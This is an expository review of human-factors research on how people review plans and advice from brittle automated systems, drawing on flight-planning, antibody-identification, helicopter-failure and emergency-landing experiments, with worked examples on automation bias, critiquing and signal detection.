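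Layton and colleagues describe this as elimination by aspects, a strategy the psychologist Amos Tversky set out in 1972. A person using it picks one feature, drops the options that do badly on it, and repeats this with other features until one option remains. It saves effort, but an early elimination can remove the best overall option. Here each elimination was a choice about only the next point on the map.

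S6 was also using the wrong map for the first part of the flight. He had zoomed in around Denver on the one-hour forecast, which showed moderate storms just south of Pueblo. Those storms probably led him to turn east, but the current weather map showed none there. The current map was the better guide because Pueblo is about 170 nautical miles from Cheyenne, and an airliner would reach it in less than half an hour. Other pilots made the same mistake and seemed unaware of which map they had open, though the researchers do not say how many.

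Drawing the route leg by leg brought pilots close enough to the storm in Case 1 to wonder about the forecast, but in Case 3 it kept S6's attention on the next leg, and S6 did not examine the overall direction. Making people do more of the planning themselves therefore does not reliably make them consider what the program left out.

### Is "overreliance" an explanation?

Layton and colleagues argue that the design of the software and the details of the case together determine which data a pilot looks at and which questions occur to him. They describe "overreliant" and "overtrusting" as "rather shallow labels" because the words do not explain what a pilot failed to look at or why.

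The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to let an automated recommendation replace their own effort to find and weigh information. On this view, the flight planners showed a tendency that people also show with other machines. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both this bias and complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, and the review offers one theoretical model for both.

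The review finds that complacency occurs when people are doing several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The pilots using the test bed did not have to fly, talk to controllers or watch instruments, so this kind of complacency is unlikely to have caused their choices, although it could add to the problem in a real cockpit.

Automation bias is harder to rule out. If it works mainly by reducing search, pilots given an automatic suggestion should look at fewer alternatives and less data than sketching-only pilots in every case. If the effect depends on the case, as Layton and colleagues argue, the difference should shrink or reverse when the map changes. The second prediction fits the exploration counts better, since the automatic-suggestion group explored fewer directions than the sketching-only group in Cases 1 and 2 but more in Cases 3 and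 4.

The record of what the pilots opened agrees with this. In Case 1, only five of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion displayed the airways between navigation points, while all ten sketching-only pilots and nine of the ten search-on-request pilots did (p < 0.013). In Case 3, the groups with and without an automatic suggestion looked at much the same things:

| Opened in Case 3 | Sketching only | Search on request | Automatic suggestion |
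|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Radar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winds | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Airways | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Pilots in the search-on-request group tended to examine the least information, but no more of them chose the poor route than in the automatic-suggestion group. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on how much information people examine.

A bias in how pilots weighed the information fits Case 3 better. Pilots such as A9 rejected the western route for moderate turbulence but did not judge the suggested route as strictly. They treated the suggestion as the default and expected only the alternative to be justified. It is reasonable to call this automation bias, as long as the term does not imply that the pilots stopped thinking.

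S6's choice shows that people can make the same kind of error without a recommendation. But one in ten pilots made it without the recommendation, compared with four in ten who saw it, so his case doesn't show that the recommendation made no difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether it mattered that the recommendation came from a computer, since pilots might favor a colleague's route just as much. Another experiment could settle this by showing all the pilots the eastern route and telling half that it came from a computer and half that it came from a dispatcher. If both groups accepted it equally often, the problem would be starting from someone else's finished plan, and it would be a mistake to teach pilots to distrust computers.

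The case-by-case account is more useful to a designer because it identifies something to change, such as the map the pilot sees when he decides. But it predicts little about a new case until someone has worked through that case in detail. Layton and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they overlooked the uncertainty in Case 1. A general tendency at least gives a reason to expect trouble in cases nobody has studied. In the panel *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (2017), Smith, Mosier and four colleagues were still asking how a system's design affects people's performance when a situation exceeds what the technology can handle.

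### When a person knows something the algorithm does not

The pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong, and the program did not take this into account. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people combine an algorithm's advice with knowledge that it lacks. They suspected that people take a weighted average of the two predictions:

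final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

The weight w is the same for every prediction, even when the person knows something useful that the algorithm doesn't. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

An invented example shows why a fixed weight goes wrong. An algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager is a worse forecaster and would normally predict 90, but she knows that a nearby festival will add 40 sales, so she predicts 130. If she weights the two forecasts equally (w = 0.5), her final prediction is 115. If the algorithm is right apart from the festival, the shop will sell 140, so she has followed the algorithm too closely. The next week there is no festival, and she averages her 90 with the algorithm's 100 to get 95, when she should have followed the algorithm completely. No fixed weight is right in both weeks. A better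 rule is to start from the algorithm's 100 and add only the effect of what it leaves out, which is 40 in the first week and nothing in the second.

In the first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers tested feature transparency, which means showing people which factors the algorithm considers, even if its workings stay hidden. This helped participants judge when and how to depart from the advice and reduced prediction error by 25%. In the third, the researchers tried to get participants to stop averaging and instead adjust the algorithm's answer using only their private information, and error fell by 34%.

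Routes can't be averaged this way, because a path halfway between the eastern and western routes might go straight through a storm. The participants were also predicting sales, where a small adjustment usually has a small effect. But the rule for using private information still applies. A pilot could leave the forecast turbulence and fuel figures to the program, which handles them well, and concentrate on how the route would turn out if the storms moved, which the program doesn't account for. A9 did nearly the opposite, rechecking the turbulence and showing no sign of considering whether the gap would stay open.

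To follow that rule, the pilot has to know what the program ignores. The briefing for each case included the limits on the search but not the fact that it treated the forecast as certain. Stating this on the screen would be the nearest equivalent to feature transparency. The sales experiments suggest that it could help, but they don't show that pilots would act on it with a finished route in front of them.

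### What Layton and colleagues recommended

The researchers did not want to remove the route search, because pilots who could only sketch routes often wasted fuel. They proposed changing how the program presents its results and guards against mistakes, but did not test these changes in this study.

One proposal is to have the program find the best route in each class, such as one on either side of a storm, and let the pilot choose. Choosing might make him look at the weather around each route. This would probably have helped S6, who never compared east with west. The benefit to A9 is less certain, because he had both directions on the screen and still chose badly. To show a western route in Case 3, the program would have had to relax the limit of no turbulence and no precipitation, because no western route met it. If the program had also set the altitudes to avoid the worst turbulence, as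 C8 did by hand, A9 might have had no reason to reject that route.

The researchers also suggest a map that lets pilots hide or dim every airway with more than light turbulence. In Case 3, such a map could have made things worse if it didn't account for altitude, because it might have dimmed the end of the western route and left the gap between the storms looking clear.

The program could also warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing problem. This deals with the missing consideration directly and could cover routes that pilots draw themselves, but someone has to decide how close is too close. The program's route in Case 1 also ran near a forecast storm, and the researchers thought it reasonable, so a cautious setting might have led pilots to reject a sound plan. The researchers also mention a version in which the program withholds any suggestion that runs too close. That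 would stop pilots from adopting such a route by default, but they would not learn that the program had found and discarded it. Both versions protect only against dangers that the designer has thought of.

A second reviewer might notice what the first one missed. A9 and S6 both preferred the western route after they had made their decision, which offers some indirect support for this. Someone who had not just spent several minutes ruling out legs might reach that preference sooner. However, the researchers do not describe how they conducted the debriefing, and a question about the western route could itself have been a hint. The information given to the second reviewer would also matter. A dispatcher who receives only the crew's chosen route sees a finished plan on a large map, which is how eighteen of the twenty pilots in Case 1 overlooked the fork at DPR. Sending the rejected routes as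 well would give the dispatcher something to compare it with.

The simplest recommendation is to make it obvious whether the map shows current or forecast weather. This might have kept S6 from turning east to avoid storms that had not formed, but it would not have helped A9, whose error had a different cause. The researchers also suggest animating the weather over the whole flight, so that pilots can see where the storms would be when the aircraft reaches each part of the route. An animation built from one forecast could still make that forecast look more certain than it is.

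Layton and colleagues caution that, even with their own remedies, people may fixate on the alternatives the computer offers and so miss a better one or fail to notice that a suggestion is poor. In Case 3, the program would have computed both an eastern and a western route as if the forecast were certain, even though the two would look like a real choice. Adding more routes from the same search would not show the pilot how each would turn out if the storms moved.

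## Changing who works first: equipment repair and blood typing

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who received an automatic suggestion began with the program's finished route. People had different roles in two other lines of research. In one, technicians repaired equipment by running tests that a program chose. In the other, hospital laboratory technologists either let a program do part of an analysis or did the analysis themselves and received comments on it.

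These programs diagnose problems rather than plan routes. They are expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. Smith and colleagues argue that the knowledge in such a system, like an optimiser's model, is likely to be incomplete for any complex real task. In both cases a person has to notice that a confident answer rests on incomplete knowledge, so findings about the person's role may well carry over to planning.

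The error rates apply less well to flight planning. A faulty part or an antibody is already present, and further tests can usually confirm it, but the best route depends on weather that has not happened yet. Even after the flight, experts can disagree about which route was best.

### Technicians who followed the program's instructions

In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians with different amounts of experience use an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The system chose each observation or measurement, the technician made it and entered the result, and the system used that result to choose another test or identify the fault. Its designers saw the technician's role as gathering data for the machine.

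This arrangement works if the program covers the fault and the technician carries out every test as the designers intended. The researchers found that these assumptions often failed. Some situations were ones the program couldn't handle, and some equipment was in an unusual condition. Technicians had to fill in details that the instructions left out. People also made mistakes and had to work out how to recover from them.

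An invented case shows how one departure can spoil a whole session. The program prompts the technician to measure the voltage at a motor. To reach the terminals, he opens a cover, which trips a safety switch and cuts the power. He reads zero volts and enters it. The program diagnoses a failed power supply and prompts him to run a series of tests on it. Each test follows from the earlier answers, but none leads towards the real fault. A technician who remembers that the motor was humming before he opened the cover has reason to doubt the reading, but one who is only carrying out instructions may not connect the two facts.

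Roth and colleagues found that technicians who passively followed the program's instructions spent more time on unproductive lines of testing and reached dead ends more often. Technicians who formed their own view of the fault were better able to notice when the program had gone off track and bring it back.

The researchers observed how technicians chose to work rather than assigning them to be active or passive. Knowing the equipment well may have made some technicians both more active and more successful, so the study doesn't show how much a novice would gain from being told to think independently. It does undermine one reason for buying such a program, to let people with little expertise do the repairs, because the technicians needed substantial knowledge of their own to get good results from it.

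### The user as data gatherer and filter

Before that study appeared, one of its three researchers had criticised the design behind it. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) describes a typical session with a hypothetical "computer consultant". The user starts the session, and the machine controls data collection and offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, then accepts or overrides the solution.

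He argues that designers of such a system put their effort into making the machine's answers correct most of the time. The user is left with the two jobs they did not automate, which are collecting data for the machine and filtering its output by stopping bad answers and letting good ones through. People who review a generated plan have the second job.

Woods doubted that people in this position could exercise their formal authority in practice. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject what the machine offers. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious, the user may never override it. A user who distrusts the machine may look for reasons to reject everything it offers. He called this a double-bind between responsibility and authority. It doesn't usually arise when a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, because the specialist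 generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

In his example from chip design, a program lays out the wiring of an integrated circuit but leaves five wires unconnected, and the engineer has to finish the job. The engineer doesn't know why the program put the other wires where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning. The program has saved him little thinking, and he must also work around the wires it has already placed.

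In 1985, according to Woods, researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's answers. He suggested treating it as a problem in signal detection, a theory that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an objection. For plan review, the usual measure of the first is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A reviewer who rejects good and poor plans equally often has a d′ of 0.

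The invented reviewer in the opening section caught 60% of poor plans and rejected 10% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Suppose a manager tells this reviewer to be more suspicious, and the rates rise to 90% and 40%. The reviewer now catches 45 of the 50 poor plans instead of 30, but rejects 380 of the 950 good plans instead of 95. The d′ is still 1.53 (1.28 + 0.25), because the reviewer objects more often but is no better at telling poor plans from good ones. A reviewer who caught 90% of poor plans and still rejected only 10% of good ones would have a d′ of 2.56. Changing the person's role is worthwhile mainly if it raises d′, since a manager can get more objections just by telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

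A program can display its confidence to help people filter its answers. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports an experiment in which people received diagnoses from an automated decision-maker along with a confidence level. When the confidence was higher, people examined less information and were more likely to accept the diagnosis, even when it was wrong.

Following a confidence figure makes sense if the figure is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A brittle program cannot provide such a figure in the cases its knowledge doesn't cover, because it calculates its confidence from the same incomplete knowledge as its answer. A flight planner that treats the forecast as certain would have no basis for lowering its confidence in a route between two storms. Woods also points out that confidence figures often show only how the program ranks its answers, but are displayed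 as if the differences between them were meaningful, so a user may read 0.9 as much safer than 0.7 without good reason.

He also considers whether users could filter the machine's answers by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. He was not enthusiastic, because the person and the machine would both be doing the same job, and he was unsure whether that is more reliable than having each contribute something different. He preferred a program that helps people reach their own decision, for example by warning that a step's requirements are not met, reminding them of relevant information or pointing out side effects. One early example he cites is ATTENDING, a program that commented on a physician's plan for managing a patient.

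### How a critiquing program works

A program of this sort is called a critiquing system, or critic. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, explains that an expert system takes in a description of the problem and produces a solution, while a critic also takes in the person's own partial or complete solution and comments on it.

Critics produce the comments in two main ways. A differential critic works out its own solution and reports where the person's differs. An analytical critic checks the person's solution against rules about what a good solution should contain or avoid. It does not need its own solution, so it can be useful even with limited knowledge. For example, a program that can only calculate fuel reserves could not plan a flight, but it could warn a pilot that a route leaves too little fuel.

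Irandoust writes that critiquing can, in principle, address two weaknesses of expert systems: their knowledge does not cover every case, and users must accept or reject a solution that they took no part in producing and may not fully understand. The antibody studies tested whether critiquing helps in practice with cases that the system's knowledge does not cover.

### Identifying antibodies in a patient's blood

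Red blood cells carry inherited markers called antigens. A patient who has been pregnant or received a transfusion may have antibodies against antigens their own cells lack. If donated blood carries one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the donated cells. A laboratory technologist therefore has to identify the patient's antibodies before choosing blood.

The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the liquid part of the blood that contains the antibodies, with red cells from a series of donors whose antigens are known. Clumping shows that an antibody has reacted with something on that donor's cells. If a donor's cells carry an antigen and do not react, the patient probably has no antibody against it, so the technologist rules that antibody out.

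The following example is invented, though E, K and Jka are real antigens. A real panel is much larger, with more donors and many more antigens. "Two copies" means the donor inherited the gene for Jka from both parents, so the donor's cells usually carry more of the antigen.

| Donor | E | K | Jka | Reaction with the patient's serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Absent | Two copies | Yes |
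| 2 | Present | Absent | Two copies | Yes |
| 3 | Absent | Present | One copy | No |
| 4 | Absent | Absent | Absent | No |

Suppose a program follows a simple rule and crosses out every antigen on a non-reacting cell. Donor 3 did not react, so the program crosses out K and Jka. That leaves E, which fits every row of the table because both donors with E reacted and both without it did not. The program reports an antibody against E.

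But a weak antibody against Jka could produce the same results. It might react with cells that carry a double amount of Jka and fail to react visibly with donor 3's single amount. Before ruling out Jka, a careful technologist would test another donor whose cells have a double amount of Jka and no E. If those cells clump, E cannot be the explanation.

The program's answer, like a poor plan, meets every condition in its rules, but the patient could still receive blood that carries Jka and have a serious reaction.

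### Doing part of the work, or commenting on it

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Critiquing vs. Partial Automation*, compared two versions of a program that supported this task. One version did part of the analysis for the technologist, while the other critiqued the technologist's own analysis. On cases beyond the program's competence, only the version that did part of the analysis induced new errors.

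This comparison is more important for plan review because it is between two ways of using a program's knowledge. A benefit over people with no program could come simply from having any computer help. Here both groups had help from a program with gaps in its knowledge, and the errors appeared when the program did some of the work for the technologists.

The next study tested whether critiquing was better than no support. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of medical technologists. The treatment group used AIDA, a critiquing expert system, and the control group had no decision support. A full account appeared in *Human Factors* in 1999.

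The technologists who used the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often over the four cases combined (p < 0.000005). The evidence that the critic helped overall is therefore far stronger than the evidence from any single flight-planning case.

However, that p-value covers all four cases together, and the program's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of them. A large benefit on the other three could produce the combined result even if critiquing did nothing on the fourth. For that fourth case, Guerlain and colleagues report "a trend for improved performance". Researchers usually use "trend" for a difference in the hoped-for direction that is not statistically significant. The 1995 abstract gives no error rates or p-values for individual cases.

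A real benefit could easily produce only a trend on one case. If each group had twenty technologists, and ten in the control group and five in the critiquing group answered wrongly, the critiquing group would have half as many errors, but Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.19. A trend on a single case is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or even some harm.

The direction of the result still matters because the concern about brittle programs is that they make people perform worse. On the fourth case, the critic could plausibly have led technologists to abandon correct answers. If it had done so often, the critiquing group would probably have done worse than the controls, but it did not.

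Technologists may have done better on that case without recognising the gap in the program's knowledge. The critic could have handled the other steps of the analysis well and prevented ordinary slips, such as misreading a row or forgetting to eliminate an antigen, while technologists dealt with the difficult step in the same way as the control group. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to count how often technologists overruled the critic when it was wrong and how often they followed it.

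### Why forming a judgement first might protect people

According to Guerlain and colleagues, the two roles differ in what the person has available when the computer responds. People who use a critic do the task themselves and get feedback on their work. The program can look for errors in their reasoning, and they can compare its reasoning with their own.

In the invented panel, a program that does part of the work would cross out K and Jka before the technologist began. She would see only E left on the chart, and E would fit the four reactions when she checked it. Nothing on the chart would prompt her to ask whether the program should have eliminated Jka, so to discover the mistake she would have to redo a step that appeared complete.

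With a critic, she starts with the bare results. At donor 3, she checks how many copies of the gene the donor has before deciding whether to cross out Jka. She leaves it open because the donor has only one. The program, which uses the simpler rule, then displays a message that she has failed to eliminate Jka. The message is wrong, but she has just thought about that step, so she can compare the message with her own reason and see that the program's rule ignores the number of copies, a mistake that was invisible in the finished chart.

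This protection depends on the person knowing something relevant and using it. A technologist who had forgotten about weak antibodies would cross out Jka herself, and one who remembered the rule but was unsure of it might follow the critic's message. Guerlain and colleagues tested people with professional training, and wrong advice from a critic might affect students differently.

The explanation fits Case 1 of the flight-planning study, where drawing a route leg by leg led pilots to look closely at where it came near the storm. But it doesn't fit S6 or C8 in Case 3. S6 drew the poor eastern route himself, and C8 asked for the program's eastern route early on and still worked out a better one. Working first makes a person more likely to have their own reason at the critical step, but they may still have none, or a bad one.

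The critic may also have helped because technologists who knew it would comment on each step checked their work more carefully before seeing its comments. To test this, a comparison group could do the task expecting comments but receive them only after giving a final answer. If this group did as well as the group with immediate comments, the content of the comments would matter less than the expectation of being checked.

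### Applying a critic to the two storm routes

In the opening section's example, the planning program treated the forecast as certain and chose the eastern route, through the gap, over a western route that burned 800 lb more fuel. A critic built on the same model would behave as follows:

| Route the pilot draws | Differential critic | Analytical critic that checks fuel and forecast weather |
|---|---|---|
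| East, through the gap | No comment, because it chose the same route | No comment, because the forecast is clear and there is enough fuel |
| West, around the storms | Warning that the route burns 800 lb more than necessary | No comment, because the route meets every rule |

Neither critic protects against the mistake of going east. If the gap has a good chance of closing, the differential critic also raises a false objection to the western route, which is the better one. A pilot who went west because the gap might close can answer that objection, but one who went west out of habit might switch to the eastern route and end up worse off than without the critic.

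The lack of a comment could also do harm, because a pilot who has drawn the eastern route and sees no warning may take this as confirmation, even though the program never checked whether the gap would stay open. This danger arises when a person and a machine do the same job and lack the same knowledge.

A critic helps most when it has information that the person tends to overlook. In Case 2 of the flight-planning study, a critic could have warned the sketching-only pilots who went south that they were flying into a headwind. The program had good information about the winds, so the warning would have been correct. The pilots would still have drawn their own routes in Case 1, where doing so led them to leave more room around the storm. Layton and colleagues did not test a version of the program that critiqued pilots' routes, so this is a prediction.

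### The price of doing the work by hand

People buy planning software largely to save work. Critiquing software loses much of that benefit because the person must produce a solution before the software can critique it.

As a rough estimate of the extra time this can take, suppose that reviewing a finished plan takes three minutes and drawing one up with a critic takes fifteen. Over the 1,000 plans in the opening section's example, the extra twelve minutes per plan add up to 200 hours. The reviewer in that example let 20 poor plans through. If critiquing cut that number to 10, avoiding each poor plan would take 20 extra hours of work. An airline might gladly accept that to keep an aircraft out of a thunderstorm, but a delivery company trying to avoid late arrivals probably would not. The calculation assumes that people working by hand introduce no poor plans of their own, but the long detours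 of some sketching-only pilots suggest that they would.

Some problems are too large for a person to solve first and then have a program critique the result. A technologist can analyse a panel of blood cells and a pilot can draw a route across several states, but nobody can draw up a good timetable for hundreds of aircraft by hand. A person could still make the few decisions that depend most on constraints the program doesn't model and leave the rest to the program, but someone has to know in advance which decisions those are.

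One argument for spending the extra time is that it keeps people in practice. Woods shares Bainbridge's concern about lost skills and applies it to people who filter a machine's answers. A technologist who analyses every panel keeps using the knowledge needed to spot a wrong comment. A single-session experiment would miss this benefit, because people who have just begun to rely on a program have had no time to forget how to work without it.

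A program can also help during the work but give its own answer only later. Zhang's thesis on AI decision support concludes that recommendations can be beneficial but should come towards the end of the decision-making process. The person would then have their own judgement to compare with the recommendation, and would have had help gathering and organising the information. This takes longer than approving a finished plan, and a pilot dealing with an emergency may not have the time.

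## Replanning in the cockpit: time pressure, emergencies and diversions

The time a pilot has to judge a computer's advice depends on what has gone wrong. A failing engine may leave only seconds, while a stuck rudder may leave a quarter of an hour to plan the landing. The pilots in the 1994 flight-planning study had only the weather to deal with and no aircraft to fly. Later experiments put people under more pressure and tested other gaps in the computer's information, such as damage on one wing or a sick passenger.

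### An instruction to shut down the wrong engine

*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes an experiment with twelve US Army helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator. The researchers added a cockpit screen that named each fault and sometimes gave instructions for dealing with it. Each pilot faced fourteen failures while flying medical staff to a crash site. An experimenter acted as the second pilot and worked the controls only as the pilot directed.

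In the last failure, engine 1 was losing power and engine 2 was keeping the helicopter in the air. The screen wrongly showed a shaft failure on engine 2 and an instruction to shut that engine down. The ordinary instruments were correct, and the torque readings, which show how much turning force each engine delivers, were the reverse of what a shaft failure on engine 2 would produce. But engine 1's speed was low, which fitted both faults, so a pilot who only glanced at the instruments could think they confirmed the screen.

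| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Disregarded the screen and handled the real fault | 5 |
| Began to follow the screen, noticed the conflict and recovered | 2 |
| Reduced power on the good engine, then stopped and landed | 1 |
| Shut down the good engine and crashed | 4 |

All twelve pilots had handled a similar fault correctly earlier in the session, so the four who crashed knew enough to avoid crashing. More flying experience did not seem to help. But in the failure just before this one, the screen had shown a correct warning that no other instrument gave, so the pilots had good reason to believe it the next time. With only twelve pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from 10% to 65%.

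The helicopter pilots' screen displayed something false, whereas a planner with an unmodeled constraint leaves something out. The helicopter pilots should have had the easier task, because their instruments contradicted the screen. A pilot looking at a forecast gap between two storms has no such reading to compare it with. The two pilots who recovered also benefited from acting in stages. They reduced power or set the good engine to idle before shutting it down, which gave them time to notice the conflict and reverse what they had done.

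### Fifteen minutes to plan a landing

The second experiment in Pritchett's report is closer to plan review. Chen and Pritchett also published it as *Development and evaluation of a cockpit decision-aid for emergency trajectory generation* (2001). Twelve airline pilots planned and flew emergency landings in a desktop simulator of a Boeing 747. They had fifteen minutes to plan while an imaginary first officer flew the aircraft. Then they took the controls and had to line up with the runway.

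Such a plan is hard to work out because each action affects the next. A steep descent can raise the aircraft's speed, and a faster aircraft needs more room to turn, so it may fly past the line of the runway and have to come back. The researchers' program, the Emergency Flight Planner, took a list of actions, such as a turn to a new heading or a descent to 8,000 feet, and simulated the path they would produce, usually in under two seconds. It drew in red any part of the path that exceeded the aircraft's limits.

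Each pilot flew six emergencies, two with each of three aids:

- **Charts only.** The pilot had paper charts and a circular slide rule.
- **Own plan.** The pilot also had the program, but it opened with an empty list. He or she entered a plan, and the program predicted the result. This is close to critiquing.
- **Ready-made plan.** The program opened with a complete plan, which the pilot could accept, change or delete.

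Three of the emergencies affected how the aircraft flew: an engine failure, a stuck rudder and a spoiler (a panel on the wing that reduces lift) that had opened by accident. In the other three, the aircraft flew normally but had to land quickly because of smoke in the cabin, a cargo fire or a medical emergency. The ready-made plans did not account for this difference. They all took 13 to 14 minutes and kept within the published speed limits. A captain might accept some strain on the flaps to land sooner with a fire on board, but probably not with a damaged aircraft.

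The pilots landed significantly faster in the urgent emergencies (p < 0.001) and exceeded the flap speed limits more often. Several said they thought the published limits included a margin of about 10 knots. In the urgent cases, some exceeded even that margin.

In six of the 72 flights, the pilot had not established a stable approach by 500 feet above the ground and would have had to go around. Four of the six failures came during rapid descents in urgent emergencies, and none of those four pilots was following a plan in the program. They saw that speed mattered, which the ready-made plans ignored, but hurrying without a calculated path led them into another error. A reviewer therefore has to recognise what a plan leaves out and also work out whether the repaired plan is any good, which can be as hard as planning from the beginning when the manoeuvres are tightly linked.

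Pilots took longer to land with the own-plan version than with either of the other aids (p = 0.035), although it should have helped by letting them test their ideas before flying them. They also reported a higher workload while planning. The plans they entered were on average a minute and a half longer than the ready-made ones, so following their own plans may have prolonged the flight.

This contrasts with the antibody experiments, in which laboratory technologists made fewer errors with a critiquing program. One reason may be that the pilots had to enter each action through a keypad they found cumbersome and sometimes confusing. The result is good evidence against using that interface in an emergency, but weaker evidence against having pilots plan first. When the pilots compared the aids in pairs, the ready-made plan received 68% of the overall preference, charts 21%, and the version in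 which pilots entered their own plan 11%.

### A plan based on the wrong damage

Each pilot then flew a seventh emergency, in which the aircraft had lost part of its roll control and could not turn left as well as usual. The program calculated every path, including the ready-made plan, as if the aircraft had trouble turning right instead.

Four pilots had each aid, so eight had the program and four had only charts. Four of the eight with the program followed its path, and three of those four flew past the line of the runway. Two of the other eight pilots also overshot. This difference in overshoot rates could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.22). The overshoots of pilots who followed the program's path added about three minutes and 12 nautical miles compared with flights that did not use the program.

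Half the pilots with the program did not follow its faulty path, but some of them may have rejected it without noticing the fault, so the catch rate may be below 50%. Pilots had also set aside the program's plans in the earlier emergencies, when its predictions were sound. Some doubted the ready-made plans, and others had trouble entering their own. To count catches, the researchers would have had to find out why each pilot rejected the path.

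The pilots also had little chance to find the error while planning, because they were not yet flying the aircraft. On a real flight, a captain could ask the first officer for a gentle turn in each direction and compare the results with the program's prediction. This would take a minute or two and test the part of the model most likely to be wrong after damage.

### From 20 seconds to two minutes

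Two experiments reported in 2002 varied the time allowed for replanning. Participants saw a route on a computer screen. When the surroundings suddenly changed, they had to move points on the route before time ran out. The first experiment used four time limits between 20 and 55 seconds, and the second used four between 20 and 125 seconds. A good route kept away from hazards, reached the target on time and stayed within the fuel limit.

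Participants worked with one of four levels of automation:

| Automation | What the program handled | What it left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Hazards, arrival time and fuel |
| Hazard avoidance | Exposure to hazards | Arrival time and fuel |
| Time and fuel | Arrival time and fuel | Hazards |
| Combined | Hazards, arrival time and fuel | Any further improvement |

The less time people had, the more automation helped. However, people made more routing errors with the partial versions, which handled only some of the requirements, than with the combined version or no automation.

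This is a problem for the idea that a program can handle what is in its model and a person can add the rest. The sales-forecasting experiments described earlier supported that division of work, but a forecaster can simply add a correction to the algorithm's figure. A route is harder to correct because a change that meets one requirement can break another. Suppose a program draws a route around a hazard, but the route uses too much fuel. The person shortens it by moving one point, and the new leg crosses the hazard. The person must then solve both problems at once, with less time left and starting from a route the program drew. This may explain the errors, but confirming it would require a record of people's successive changes.

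People were reluctant to change the route when they got the most automated suggestions, which took account of all three requirements, even when they could have improved it significantly. People who are slow to improve a route on criteria they can see on the screen seem unlikely to reject it over a criterion that isn't shown.

### The Emergency Landing Planner and the long runway

NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner for crews who have to land a damaged airliner. The planner estimates how the damage affects the way the aircraft flies, looks for safe paths to nearby runways and ranks them by risk. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) summarises an early simulator test of the planner by Meuleau and colleagues (2013). In very poor weather, pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with the planner than with other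 aids.

Many of those pilots preferred a long runway to a short one, even when the short one had better weather and wind. Those who chose a worse diversion for its long runway tended to crash fatally in the simulator. A longer runway gives a damaged aircraft more room to stop only if the crew can reach it and land. The planner took into account more of the relevant factors than the pilots did, and overruling it was dangerous. These were false rejections, as defined earlier, and they had far worse consequences than the 400 lb of fuel in the opening section's example.

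Ho and colleagues thought the pilots might not have taken such risks if the display had made the risks clear. That is a good argument for showing pilots a planner's risk estimates, but only if the estimates cover the factors that matter on that flight.

### A sick passenger outside the model

In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, twelve commercial pilots worked through six diversions on a computer, without a time limit. In three, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots had facts that the planner lacked: a passenger was seriously ill, a windshield had shattered, or the cabin had lost pressure. The best choice of airport could then depend on medical or maintenance facilities, which the planner did not consider.

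The researchers gave each pilot two diversions at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the pilot saw the possible airports with their weather, runways, facilities and flight paths. The middle level added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt. The highest level also gave reasons for the estimate, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

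An invented example shows what these additions leave out. Suppose a passenger has had a heart attack and there are two airports within reach:

| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of landing at the first attempt | 93% | 80% |
| Chance that local medical facilities can meet the need | 25% | 100% |
| Chance of both, if the two are independent | 23% | 80% |

The planner recommends A. The middle level of explanation shows the pilot that A is 13 percentage points better, and the highest level adds that A has a longer runway and clearer weather. These facts are true, but they favour the wrong airport. An explanation based only on the factors the planner used cannot mention the passenger, because the passenger was not one of them. A note that the planner does not take medical facilities into account would be more useful than more detail about the runway.

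The pilots first rated how safe each diversion was, leaving aside the reason for it. They then ranked the diversions using everything they knew, including that reason. Ho and colleagues compared these rankings with the planner's and with those of subject matter experts. The comparison with the experts is more useful because departing from the planner's ranking should bring a pilot closer to the experts if the reason is a sick passenger, but not if it is a whim.

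The task still made it unusually easy to use the facts the planner left out. During training, the researchers explained which factors the planner considered. Each airport's page showed colour-coded ratings of its medical and maintenance facilities, and the researchers told the pilots that the safest diversion might not be the best. Pilots who rank the airports well under these conditions can weigh an omitted fact when prompted, but might not think of it on their own. The pilots at the lowest level also had no recommendation to resist, because the researchers had shuffled the list to hide the planner's order.

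The study's main finding is that the amount of explanation affected trust. The researchers measured trust by adding up pilots' agreement with eight statements, including that they would be comfortable letting the system make a diversion decision for them. With a sick passenger on board, a higher score on that statement could be a bad sign. The rankings in the three cases with missing facts test the safeguard better, but the twelve pilots produced only 36 such rankings, about twelve for each level of explanation.

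### Six aircraft and a percentage

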